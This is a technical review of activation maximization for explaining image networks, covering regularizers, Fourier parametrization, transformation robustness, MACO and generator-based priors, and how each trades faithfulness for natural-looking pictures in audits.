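# Activation maximization: the tradeoff between natural-looking and faithful explanations

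## What activation maximization does and how to judge its results

Activation maximization is a way of finding out what a part of a neural network responds to. A researcher picks one part of a trained network, searches for an input that makes this part respond as strongly as possible, and presents that input as an explanation of what the part detects. Most of the work is on image classifiers, so the result is usually a picture, called a feature visualization.

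*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), traces activation maximization to experiments in the 1950s in which Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex. One cell fired for a bar of light, but only at certain positions and angles. Hubel and Wiesel had to try stimuli one after another, whereas someone studying an artificial network can calculate how to change every pixel to get a stronger response.

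Without constraints, though, this search usually produces an image that looks like television static. To get pictures people can interpret, researchers steer the search towards realistic images, which makes it hard to tell how much of the picture reflects the network and how much the steering.

### Units and the search

An image network passes a grid of pixel values through a series of layers, and each layer computes many numbers from those in the layer before it, using weights fixed by training. Each of these computed numbers is an activation. A unit is whichever part of the network the researcher wants to explain. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) lists the main options: a single neuron at one position, a channel (the same detector applied at every position in the image), or the output for one class. A unit can also be a direction in activation space, meaning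 a weighted combination of neurons.

The search tries to solve one problem:

maximize f(x) − λR(x)

Here x is the input (three numbers per pixel for a color image), and f(x) is the unit's activation when the network receives x. R(x) is the regularizer, a number that is large for inputs the researcher wants to avoid. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much the regularizer counts against the activation; at λ = 0 the search is unconstrained. Researchers can also favor some inputs over others without a penalty, for example by shifting the image at random or allowing only images that a second network can generate.

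The usual way to search is gradient ascent. It starts from random noise or a blank image and computes the gradient ∇f(x), which gives, for each pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel's value went up slightly. Then it moves the whole image a small step of size ε in the direction that improves the objective:

new x = x + ε(∇f(x) − λ∇R(x))

Activation maximization uses the same calculus as training a network, but it adjusts the image and keeps the weights fixed. Olah and colleagues adjusted each image 2,560 times. The process ends at a local maximum, so a higher one may exist elsewhere.

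We can solve for the picture by hand when the unit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, f(x) = w·x + b. The gradient is w everywhere, so with λ = 0 gradient ascent keeps moving the image in the direction of w forever. If R(x) is the sum of the squared pixel values, the two gradients balance when w = 2λx, so the best input is w/(2λ), a scaled copy of the unit's weights. For units deeper in a network, the gradient depends on the input, and the picture shows only where one run of gradient ascent ended.

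For a class output, the search can maximize either the logit, which is the classifier's raw score for the class, or the probability. The softmax function computes the probability by dividing the exponential of the class's logit by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximized the logit, arguing that a search can raise the probability of "dog" by lowering the scores of every other class. Their images from probabilities were less clear. Olah and colleagues found the same but suggest another possible reason, that the softmax makes the probability hard to maximize. The algebra in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues supports this. The gradient of a probability includes the probability itself as a factor, so with a thousand classes and a random starting image, the gradient is almost zero. Taking the logarithm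 of the probability removes this factor. Maximizing the logit also has a drawback. An image that maximizes the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the "impala" output as well, because the two antelopes look alike, so it may not show what is particular to the chosen unit.

### From 2009 to 2017

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced activation maximization and gave it its name. The researchers worked with small images, using handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and patches of natural scenes of 12 × 12. After each step, they rescaled the image so that its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) matched the dataset average, and they imposed no other constraint. Most runs from nine random starting points reached roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because the mathematics doesn't guarantee this.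 On patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the runs no longer agreed. They also compared the method with two others, but acknowledged that they had no objective measure, only the visual impression that activation maximization gave "more interesting results".

Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, over a million photographs in a thousand classes, and added the squared-norm penalty from the example above. After that, most of the effort went into making the pictures look better. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new regularizers because earlier versions of the idea "produced less recognizable images". Other groups added smoothness penalties and random shifts in 2015, and image generators in 2016. In 2017, Olah and colleagues wrote that nearly every notable paper in the field had an approach to regularization as one of its main points.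 The basic method has hardly changed since. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), Zhu and Cangelosi start from the same objective and gradient step for three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that treats an image as a sequence of patches.

### Where the noise comes from

The 2019 survey gives a typical example of an unconstrained search. The search started from a random image and repeatedly changed it to increase a standard classifier's "bell pepper" output. The classifier labeled the result a bell pepper, but a person sees fine specks whose colors change rapidly across the image, which researchers call high-frequency noise.

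Part of the cause is how networks shrink images. A convolution slides a small window of weights across the image, and its stride is the distance the window moves each time. With a window three pixels wide and a stride of two, the first position covers pixels 1 to 3, the second 3 to 5, and the third 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 therefore fall in two windows, while pixels 4 and 6 fall in only one. When the gradient travels back from the unit to the image, each pixel receives a contribution from every window that covers it, so pixel 3 receives twice as many as pixel 4. In two dimensions, some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others, which creates a checkerboard pattern. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, analyzed this effect mainly in networks that generate images, and pointed out that the backward pass through any convolution is the same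 operation as the deconvolution those networks use.

Pooling adds a rougher kind of noise. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small neighborhood, so that value's position receives the entire gradient and its neighbors receive none, as the gradient formula in Simonyan and colleagues shows. Odena and colleagues suspected this of causing the less orderly specks, and Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) later measured the effect in *Saliency Strikes Back*. They were studying attribution maps, which mark the pixels of a given image that mattered for a decision, but these maps rely on the same kind of gradient. In ResNet50, a common image classifier, high-frequency power jumped at each max-pooling step. It did much the same in an untrained ResNet50, where the noise can't reflect anything the network has learned. Replacing max pooling with average pooling changed the result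 sharply. Filtering out high frequencies made less difference to vision transformers, so the explanation may not fully apply to them.

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) gives a more general argument that does not depend on these layers. It proves that taking a gradient amplifies a function's high-frequency components, while averaging over perturbed inputs damps them. The slope of a wave is proportional to its frequency, so rapid fluctuations in a unit's response can dominate the gradient even when they contribute little to the response itself.

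In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) offer a hypothesis for why a network responds so strongly to images that resemble nothing in its training data. A classifier learns to draw boundaries between classes, but its training does not require it to judge whether an image is plausible. In a space with many thousands of dimensions, the region it classifies as "bell pepper" can be vastly larger than the part that contains photographs of peppers, so an image deep inside this region can score high while lying far from all of them. Some search methods find such images less easily than others. When Nguyen and colleagues mutated pixels at random and kept the improvements, without using gradients, 20,000 generations produced static that scored 99% or more for only 45 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

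The noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are photographs with changes too small for people to notice that make a network give the wrong label. The search is nearly the same except for its starting point. If it starts from a photograph of a school bus, a tiny change can be enough to get the label "ostrich", whereas a search that starts from random pixels tends to end in static. Odena and colleagues wondered whether uneven gradients also make adversarial examples worse by giving a few pixels outsized influence, but they didn't test this. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they did not fully understand why the noise forms. A later section considers whether the noise reflects how the network works or is only a by-product of the search.

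### The spectrum of regularization

Olah and colleagues ordered the remedies by how strongly each one restricts the search. The order starts with no constraint at all, followed by frequency penalties, which discourage fine patterns, and transformation robustness, which requires an image that still activates the unit after small shifts and rotations. Learned priors are stronger and keep the search close to what a model of real images can produce. At the far end, the researcher synthesizes nothing and instead searches a dataset for the real images that activate the unit most.

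According to the survey, weak constraints avoid misleading correlations but reveal less about how the network behaves in real use, while strong constraints give realistic examples "at risk of misleading correlations". In the survey's example, the photograph that most activates a unit shows a bird on a branch. The unit may respond to the bird or to the branch, and we can't tell which from the photograph because the two appear together in the dataset. A search that is free to generate a branch without a bird could help us tell.

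The argument is sound but limited. Olah and colleagues supported it with selected pictures, not measurements, and one of their own cases complicates it. A synthetic picture of one unit, made with moderate constraints, showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Further pictures, made to differ from the first, had no eyes and suggested fur texture. Real images supported the fur interpretation, including a photograph of a spoon whose color and texture happened to resemble dog fur. A synthetic picture can therefore also mislead by showing only one version of what a unit responds to, and in this case images from the dataset helped correct the mistake.

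The survey also interprets the regularizer in terms of probability, as an assumption about which images are plausible. R(x) corresponds to −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability of encountering the image x. The squared-norm penalty then corresponds to a bell curve around the average image, and a generator corresponds to a much more detailed p(x). With no regularizer, all images count as equally likely, so static is as acceptable as any photograph, and there are far more possible images of static. Under this interpretation, every regularized image is a compromise between what activates the unit and what someone assumed about images beforehand.

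### Four tests of faithfulness

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines a faithful explanation in the usual way, as one that reports what the model does rather than what a human would do with the same input. But measures of faithfulness can disagree. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. One measures whether the words an explanation selects are enough by themselves to support the prediction, and another measures whether the prediction suffers when those words are removed. If a review contains two damning words and either is enough for the prediction, an explanation that selects only one does well on the first measure and badly on the second. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that auditors have to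 say which measure they use and justify the choice. They were writing about explanations of single decisions, but the advice also applies to synthetic pictures, where "faithful" can mean at least four things.

1. Activation: the picture strongly drives the unit. Running the network once gives the number, though it needs a standard of comparison, such as the highest activation that any real image produces.
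2. Processing: the network processes the picture as it processes real inputs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, test this layer by layer, by correlating the activations that a picture causes with those that photographs of the same class cause. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of one class and 0 the similarity between photographs of different classes.
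3. Prediction: the picture lets a person predict the unit's response to new inputs. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish three grades of success, which are the exact value, the value within some margin, and merely whether the response will be nearer the unit's maximum or its minimum.
4. Origin: the picture's content comes from the network under study and not from the regularizer. One way to check is to keep the regularizer fixed and change the network in a known way. Nguyen and colleagues, in their survey, trained a classifier on photographs with swapped color channels, then made pictures through a generator that had learned from ordinary photographs. The pictures came out in the swapped colors, so the color had come from the classifier. About shapes the experiment is silent.

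An image can do well on one test and fail another. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues ran gradient ascent on images until an ImageNet classifier assigned the target class a probability of 99.99%. Most of the resulting images were unrecognizable. They pass the activation test almost perfectly, but they almost certainly fail the prediction test, since a person who can't tell what an image shows can't use it to predict which photographs the unit will respond to. Nguyen and colleagues didn't ask anyone to make such predictions. When they added a regularizer, the images became more recognizable and the network's confidence fell slightly.

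Work on attribution maps makes a distinction similar to the one between the activation and processing tests. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) separates getting the right output from getting it through hidden representations like those of the original image, because a network can reach the same output through different representations.

### What an auditor needs, and what looks good

An auditor inspects a network that someone else built, to find faults before they do harm. Accuracy scores can miss some of these faults. If a programming error had caused the swapped color channels, for example, the accuracy score might have looked normal, but the pictures would still have revealed the error. The survey describes a subtler fault in a network that writes captions. Researchers searched for synthetic images that would produce the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch" and got branches with no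 bird. They then removed the bird from a real photograph with editing software, and the network still reported one. The branch was a spurious feature, a cue that the network used even though it isn't part of the concept. The synthetic images only suggested this fault, so the edited photograph was needed to confirm it.

For an audit, the prediction and origin tests matter most. An auditor wants to know what the network will do with inputs nobody has tried yet. The auditor also needs to know which features come from the network, because a regularizer built from ordinary photographs may add familiar content and show a normal dog where the network relies on something else. The developer may also have reasons to hide a fault. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a startup that alters its model to get past a regulator's inspection, and they warn that passing a check like their processing test is necessary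 for trust but not sufficient.

The field has often treated pleasing pictures as if they were faithful explanations. The 2019 survey compares seven methods side by side and prefers the one with the most natural colors and realistic structure, though it acknowledges that this judgment is subjective. That may do no harm when a designer is choosing among methods. But an auditor who raises λ until the "dog" picture looks like a dog is choosing the explanation to match the expected answer.

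A clearer picture isn't necessarily less faithful. Researchers have studied this directly on attribution maps. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) warns that smoothing improves clarity but may move an explanation away from the original model. However, Muzellec and colleagues found that removing high frequencies from the gradient raised the faithfulness score of the simplest kind of map from 0.18 to 0.28. That score tracks how the network's confidence changes as pixels are added or removed in order of their supposed importance. Some gain was to be expected, because they had chosen how much to filter by maximizing the same score on separate images. On a second measure, which correlates a map's values with the drop in confidence when random sets of pixels are blanked out, the result went from 0.40 to 0.39. Muzellec and colleagues attribute the lack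 of improvement to a bias in this measure, which gives even random maps higher scores if they contain more high-frequency detail.

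## Frequency penalties and transformation robustness

The mildest methods for reducing the noise don't need a detailed model of real images. Researchers penalize fine detail, change the coordinates used in the search, or shift and rotate the image during it. Each method still partly determines what the picture shows, and for simple units we can calculate how much.

### Penalties on pixel values and fine detail

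The squared-norm (L2) penalty from the first section keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating the picture. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski and colleagues applied it by multiplying the whole image by a number slightly below 1 after every gradient step. Some such limit is necessary because, in many networks, activations rise in proportion to the image's contrast. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) capped the intensity of each pixel and also penalized its sixth power, because with the cap alone the pixels tended to drift to the extremes.

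An L2 penalty treats fine and coarse detail alike. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each with a frequency (how many cycles fit across the image), an amplitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). Up to a constant factor, the sum of the squared pixel values equals the sum of the squared amplitudes, so a wave's frequency does not affect how much it is penalized.

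Total variation targets fine detail by penalizing differences between neighboring pixels. Leaving out constants, Mahendran and Vedaldi's version is

R(x) = Σ [(x_right − x)² + (x_below − x)²]^(β/2)

where the sum runs over all pixels and x_right and x_below are the neighbors of the pixel x. The exponent β determines how the penalty treats sharp changes. Suppose the brightness along a row has to rise from 0 to 10. With β = 1, a single jump of 10 costs 10, and so do ten steps of 1. With β = 2 the jump costs 100 and the ten steps still cost 10, so the search favors a gradual ramp. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared exponents while reconstructing a photograph from a layer's activations. With β = 1 the result had isolated spikes, since a sharp change around a tiny spot has a short boundary and costs little. With β = 2 the spikes disappeared and the image became blurrier. They used β = 2 from then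 on.

The third option is to blur the image repeatedly during the search. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and its width σ sets how far the average reaches. It leaves every wave in place but multiplies the amplitude by

exp(−2π²σ²k²)

where k is the frequency in cycles per pixel. With σ = 1 pixel, one blur keeps 99.5% of a wave 64 pixels long, 73% of a wave 8 pixels long and less than 1% of a wave 2 pixels long. After ten blurs, the 64-pixel wave still has 95% of its amplitude and the 8-pixel wave has about 5%.

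*Feature Visualization* points out that blurring is equivalent to an L2 penalty with a separate weight for each frequency. To see why, take the penalty R = Σ c(k)a(k)², where a(k) is the amplitude at frequency k and c(k) is its weight. A gradient step of size ε on λR multiplies each amplitude by 1 − 2ελc(k). This matches the blur if

2ελc(k) = 1 − exp(−2π²σ²k²) ≈ 2π²σ²k²

The approximation holds for waves much longer than the width of the blur, for which the weight grows with the square of the frequency. For the shortest waves, the weight levels off because a single blur removes almost all of them. Total variation with β = 2 gives nearly the same penalty, since it squares the difference between neighboring pixels, and in a long wave that difference is proportional to the wave's frequency.

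All of these penalties suppress real detail along with noise. A sharp edge is a sum of waves of all frequencies, and it becomes a soft ramp without the high ones. Fur, feathers and woven cloth consist largely of high-frequency waves, so a strong penalty can remove them altogether. Olah and colleagues raise this objection in *Feature Visualization* and mention a bilateral filter as a slight improvement. It preserves edges by averaging each pixel only with neighbors of similar color.

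Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, saw this loss when they varied the total variation penalty. They studied the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ran the search on its compressed representation of an image instead of on pixels. For most of the six channels they tested, a mild penalty removed noise and kept the structure. For one channel, any penalty smoothed away its characteristic feather-like textures. They also tested features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of features, few of which are active at once. Even the mildest penalty began to wash out the structure for most of these features, so they dropped the penalty. They judged all of these effects by eye.

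The choice of settings can therefore change the picture of a unit considerably. Yosinski and colleagues generated images with 300 random combinations of settings and kept four combinations after looking at the results. For the "gorilla" output, one of the four tended to give coarse patterns, another gave fine ones, and a third showed only scattered patches. The third setting blanked out the weaker half of the pixels to show the main object without its surroundings. An auditor who used it to look for a spurious feature in the background would be removing the evidence. Yosinski and colleagues advise looking at all four versions together, which at least shows how much the image depends on the settings.

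### How a penalty can reverse a unit's preference

Take a unit that responds to two waves, one with frequency 1 and amplitude a, the other with frequency 8 and amplitude b. It gives the coarse wave a weight of 1 and the fine wave a weight of 3, so its activation is a + 3b. The penalty is 0.05 times the squared frequency times the squared amplitude, and the search maximizes

a + 3b − 0.05(1²a² + 8²b²)

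At the maximum, both derivatives are zero, so 1 = 0.1a and 3 = 6.4b, which gives a = 10 and b ≈ 0.47. The unit responds three times as strongly to the fine wave as to a coarse wave of the same amplitude, yet the coarse wave in the picture has about 21 times the amplitude of the fine one. An ordinary L2 penalty of 0.05(a² + b²) would have given a = 10 and b = 30, in proportion to the weights.

Weights like these are plausible in real networks. Yosinski and colleagues measured the edge detectors in the first layer of image classifiers. The five tuned to the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90 on ImageNet photographs, and the five tuned to the finest had 5.4. A unit in the next layer that uses both kinds of information may need larger weights for the fine detectors to compensate for their weaker signals. The gradient then passes back through these larger weights and pushes the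 image towards fine patterns. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggested that this causes the noise.

In photographs, the amplitude of a wave falls roughly in inverse proportion to its frequency, so the fine wave in the example would typically be an eighth as strong as the coarse one and contribute about 38% as much to the activation. The unit's response to ordinary photographs therefore depends mostly on the coarse wave, and the penalized picture gets this order right. It exaggerates the difference, though, because the fine wave contributes only 14% as much as the coarse one in the picture. The picture is therefore slightly misleading about how the unit handles typical photographs, and wrong about which small change to an image would affect the unit most.

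Researchers disagree about whether such methods bias the result. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) regards frequency penalties and random transformations as faithful because "they only depend on the model under study". *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects that hand-designed regularizers may introduce biases from outside the model. The two-frequency example supports this objection, because the ratio of 21 to 1 comes from the squared frequency in the penalty as much as from the unit's weights. The picture therefore fails the origin test, even though the penalty contains no photographs.

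### Searching among waves instead of pixels

Researchers can also leave the objective alone and change how the search moves. With Fourier parametrization, the search adjusts the waves directly:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

Here z holds one complex number per wave, which encodes the wave's amplitude and phase. The fixed scale w multiplies each number and is larger for coarse waves. The inverse Fourier transform, F⁻¹, then adds the waves into an image. Olah and colleagues chose the scale so that all frequencies have equal energy in these new coordinates.

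Olah and colleagues treated color in a similar way. In photographs, the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together. They measured these correlations in the training set and factored the correlation matrix C as LLᵀ, using a Cholesky decomposition. The search then adjusts three uncorrelated numbers per pixel, and multiplying them by L gives the red, green and blue values. This uses very little information from the data, since a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix has only six distinct entries.

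The effect on the search follows from the chain rule. If x = Az for some fixed invertible matrix A, a gradient step on z changes the image by

εAAᵀ∇f(x)

instead of ε∇f(x). This is zero only where ∇f(x) is zero, so the change of coordinates creates no new maxima and removes none. It does change the speed. If w is 1 for the coarse wave in the example and 1/8 for the fine one, the fine wave moves 64 times more slowly. Blurring the gradient instead of the image works in the same way.

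We can follow this in the two-frequency unit with the ordinary L2 penalty, whose optimum is a = 10 and b = 30. With very small steps, when the coarse wave has reached 8.6, the fine wave has reached only 0.9. The picture at this point looks much like the one with the frequency penalty. If the search continues for long enough, the fine wave grows to 30 and the picture is the same as an ordinary search would have found. (Olah and colleagues used the optimizer Adam, which rescales each coordinate's step, so these exact speeds would not apply to their images.)

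This unit has only one maximum, so Fourier parametrization can change only the speed of the search. A deep network has many maxima, and a search that moves quickly in some directions and slowly in others may end at a different one. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their clearer pictures came from a faster search or a different maximum. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggested that it was slowly approaching the same result. But with all other regularizers switched off, Fourier parametrization still seemed to reduce fine patterns. Zhu and Cangelosi also say only that the parametrization may change which maximum the search reaches.

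Two experiments from 2026 suggest that both effects occur. Szokalski and Modrzejewski weakened the high frequencies in the gradient and got clear pictures after 100 steps. The fine artifacts returned after 1,000 or 2,000 steps at the same rate, so stopping early was part of the regularization in their setting.

The other experiment tested the order in which frequencies become available. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) studied a model that predicts brain activity from video, and searched for still images that maximized its prediction for one brain region at a time. When the search settled the coarse structure first and added finer waves later, a measure of how selectively the image drove the face region rose from 3.59 to 13.33. Because the finer waves did become available, a difference in speed alone doesn't easily explain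 the increase. The comparison covers only one region of one model, however.

Pixel coordinates are no more neutral than Fourier coordinates. Olah and colleagues show that several measures of distance give very different directions of steepest ascent for the same objective. All of these directions are valid, and one of them increases the high frequencies. Even if every run ends at a genuine maximum of the unit's activation, the coordinates and the number of steps partly determine which maximum the researcher sees.

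### Averaging over random transformations

Transformation robustness changes the objective. The search maximizes the average activation over random changes τ to the image:

maximize E_τ[f(τ(x))] − λR(x)

Computing the exact average would take too long, so each step applies one random transformation and follows the gradient of the resulting activation. Over many steps, the random variation averages out.

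The recipe from *Feature Visualization* pads the image by 16 pixels and shifts it by up to 16 pixels. It then rescales the image by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05 and rotates it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5. Finally, it shifts the image again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding. Olah and colleagues combined these transformations with Fourier parametrization.

The effect of the shifts, known as jitter, is easy to calculate for a unit that responds to a wave at one exact position. Suppose the shift is equally likely to be anything from −4 to +4 pixels, a range of 8 pixels. Averaging over these shifts multiplies the response to a wave P pixels long by

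sin(8π/P) / (8π/P)

For P = 8 the factor is zero because the shifts cover exactly one full cycle, so the wave's positive and negative effects on the activation cancel. With whole-pixel shifts, there are nine positions instead of a continuous range, and a ninth of the 8-pixel response remains, with its sign reversed. For P = 64 the factor is 0.97, so the response to the coarse wave is almost unchanged. For such a unit, jitter works like a blur applied to the unit's weights.

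For most of their pictures, Olah and colleagues instead maximized a channel's average response. Because a channel's detector runs everywhere, moving the image by one pixel moves the responses with it, and their average stays the same apart from effects at the border. Jitter would therefore not weaken an 8-pixel wave that activates the detector.

This holds exactly only if the detector is applied at every pixel, and strides prevent that. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, neighboring positions in the last pooling layer are 32 pixels apart in the image, so a small shift changes the detector's input. Jitter then penalizes patterns that depend on how the image lines up with the network's grid. These include the checkerboards from the first section, since with random shifts no pixel keeps receiving more of the gradient than its neighbors. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe jitter as a way to counterbalance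 the downsampling in the early layers. In their images for AlexNet's "tree frog" output, jitter produced larger and crisper structures.

The method assumes that the unit should respond the same way when its pattern moves, grows or tilts a little. This is reasonable for an object class, since a dog remains a dog when it moves 16 pixels to the left. But a neuron in AlexNet's first layer receives a window of only 11 × 11 pixels, so a shift of 16 pixels moves its pattern out of view. The assumption can also hide a flaw in the network. JPEG compresses photographs in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, which can leave faint edges at fixed positions. If the training photographs of one class were more heavily compressed than the rest, a network could learn to rely on these spurious edges. Jitter would tend to erase them from the picture because they depend on exact position.

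Szokalski and Modrzejewski tested four strengths of transformation. Without transformations, their pictures of single channels had dense, repeating artifacts. The mildest setting (shifts of 1 unit in the compressed image, rotations of 5 degrees, scaling by up to 1.1) reduced the artifacts and kept the structure, while stronger settings washed out the structure. But for one sparse autoencoder feature, strong transformations turned a muddy texture that resembled a crowd into a clear picture of cables. Real images that activated the feature also contained cables, so Szokalski and Modrzejewski suggest that the transformations helped the search escape a poor local maximum. That is plausible, and a mild penalty on extreme values also produced the cables. But the search produced the muddy picture too, and they preferred the cables because that picture was clearer and agreed with the real images.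 An auditor who chooses settings this way will tend to discard anything the real images do not already show.

Smoothing and jitter affect how neighboring pixels relate, but do little to make the parts of an object fit together. According to the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, hand-designed regularizers effectively match only the local statistics of real images. A picture for "bell pepper" may contain several fragments of pepper scattered across the image. The network may have learned only the shiny green skin and not the shape of a whole pepper, or the search may add fragments because this is the easiest way to raise the activation when it changes pixels one by one, and the picture alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

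### MACO

These methods work less well on newer networks. Fel and colleagues used Fourier parametrization to make ten pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with a vision transformer. On average, the pictures had far more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs. Fel and colleagues did not see this in older networks such as VGG. They suggest that favoring coarse waves at the start no longer helps in very deep networks because the fine waves eventually appear anyway, and they report that adding more transformations didn't solve the problem.

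Their alternative, MACO (short for magnitude constrained optimization), fixes the amplitude of every wave in advance, so the search can change only the phases. It works as follows:

1. Compute the Fourier transform of a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet, and average the amplitude (or magnitude) of each wave over all of them. Call the result r. This has to be done only once.
2. Choose a starting phase φ for each wave.
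3. Build the image x = F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)), which has the average amplitudes and the current phases.
4. Add random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to each pixel, then crop a random part of the image, about a quarter of it on average, and enlarge it to full size.
5. Run the network on the result, compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the phases, and update them. The amplitudes stay at r.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, 256 times in Fel and colleagues' experiments.

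The only transformations are the random crops and the noise, whereas the version of the earlier method that Fel and colleagues tested against uses ten. There is no λ to tune, and the search adjusts half as many numbers. Fel and colleagues also average the size of the gradient at each pixel over the whole run and use the result as a transparency mask, which fades out the areas that mattered least to the search.

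MACO fixes amplitudes and lets the search vary phases because phases determine most of what people notice in an image. *PhaseCLIP* (2026), a paper on classifying satellite images, describes combining the amplitudes of one scene with the phases of another. People recognize the scene that supplied the phases. Its layout, edges and objects remain, while the other scene changes only the overall texture and contrast. A network may not rely on phase to the same degree. For instance, a unit might respond to the overall strength of fine texture, which MACO has already fixed.

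In the two-frequency example, MACO would fix the amplitudes at the ratio found in typical photographs, about 8 to 1 in favor of the coarse wave. The search can shift both waves to the positions that most activate the unit, but the ratio stays the same whether the unit's weight for the fine wave is 3, 30 or 0. With a weight of 0, the fine wave would still appear, but the unit would have no influence on its phase. A MACO picture can show where edges and shapes most activate a unit, but not how strongly the unit responds to fine detail overall.

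MACO takes much less from data than a generator trained on photographs does: one average amplitude per wave and color channel, and no shapes or objects. Still, averages from ImageNet may suit medical scans or satellite images poorly, so auditing a network trained on those would require computing new averages from suitable images. Natural amplitudes also don't guarantee a natural image, since with random phases they give something like a picture of clouds. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to picture what the neurons behind a prediction respond to, and it therefore overstates the constraint's effect in saying that it ensures images within the natural distribution.

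Fel and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of MACO that matters for audits. MACO keeps pictures to the frequencies of natural images, but a picture may have to depart from those frequencies to reveal a spurious feature. Later sections cover how they scored the pictures for realism and for transfer to other networks, measured the activation lost, and tested whether the pictures help people.

### Current use

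Researchers still use the older regularizers, often several at once. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer before the output of ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, and looked for the features most active for each of ten classes. To picture a feature, Flovik maximizes

φ(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂TV(x)

where φ is the feature's activation, ‖x‖² is the squared norm and TV is total variation with β = 1. At every step, the method also pads the image by 16 gray pixels, shifts it by 8 pixels, scales and rotates it at random, and crops the center. For the feature most active on golf balls, the image developed from noise through circular shapes into objects with the dimpled texture of a golf ball.

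Flovik then tested the features by editing the network's weights. Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced the network's accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on the other classes. This is good evidence that the feature matters for recognizing churches. The edit doesn't test the pictures, because it would have had the same effect whatever they showed. Flovik had also selected each feature for its association with a class, so a picture of a golf ball was to be expected.

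Comparing pictures made under fixed settings is more informative about where their content comes from. *Probing the Probes* (2025) used the 2017 method to compare two ways of finding the direction in activation space that represents a concept, such as "boat": learning it from whole images, or from images with the object marked out. Directions learned from whole images produced pictures with more background, such as water around boats and roads under cars. The regularizers were the same for both, so they can't easily explain the difference, although the comparison covers six concepts and rests on visual impressions. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) used MACO in reverse, to search for images that activate a network's penultimate layer as little as possible. The results differed substantially among nine ImageNet models, depending on their architecture, training data and data augmentation.

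Bladon and Bent likewise used the same settings for all seven brain regions they studied. The pictures for early visual areas showed small edges, those for later areas larger curves, and those for the face region eyes, noses and mouths. They present the method as free of priors, unlike methods that use an image generator, but they built each 256 × 256 pixel image with waves from a 64 × 64 grid, which rules out any wave shorter than 8 pixels. They also worked in grayscale, because in color the search added fine texture over the face while barely changing the predicted activation (0.343, compared with 0.339 in grayscale). The differences between regions therefore come from the model, but all of the pictures lack very fine detail because of the grid.

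## Generative priors

A generative prior is a model trained on real images, so unlike frequency penalties and random shifts, it contains information about what a pepper or a bird looks like. It makes the pictures look far more realistic, but it also adds its own shapes, colors and backgrounds.

### Searching the code of a generator

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) introduced the deep generator network method, which uses a generator G, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. The search changes the code instead of the pixels.

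The generator came from earlier work by Dosovitskiy and Brox, who trained it to run part of a classifier in reverse. They passed ImageNet photographs through CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet, and recorded the 4,096 activations of a late layer called fc6. The generator learned to rebuild each photograph from these activations. They trained it to match the original pixels, to cause similar activations in CaffeNet, and to produce images that a second network would classify as real. That second network was learning at the same time to tell rebuilt images from real ones.

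With the generator's weights fixed, the search works as follows:

1. Choose a unit in the network under study and a random starting code h.
2. Run the generator to get the image G(h).
3. Run the network under study on this image and read off the unit's activation, f(G(h)).
4. Carry the gradient back through the network to the image, and from there through the generator to the code.
5. Move the code a small step in that direction, shrink it slightly, and clip each number to a range typical of real photographs (from zero to three standard deviations).
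6. Repeat, and show the last G(h) as the explanation.

The objective is therefore

maximize f(G(h)) − λ‖h‖

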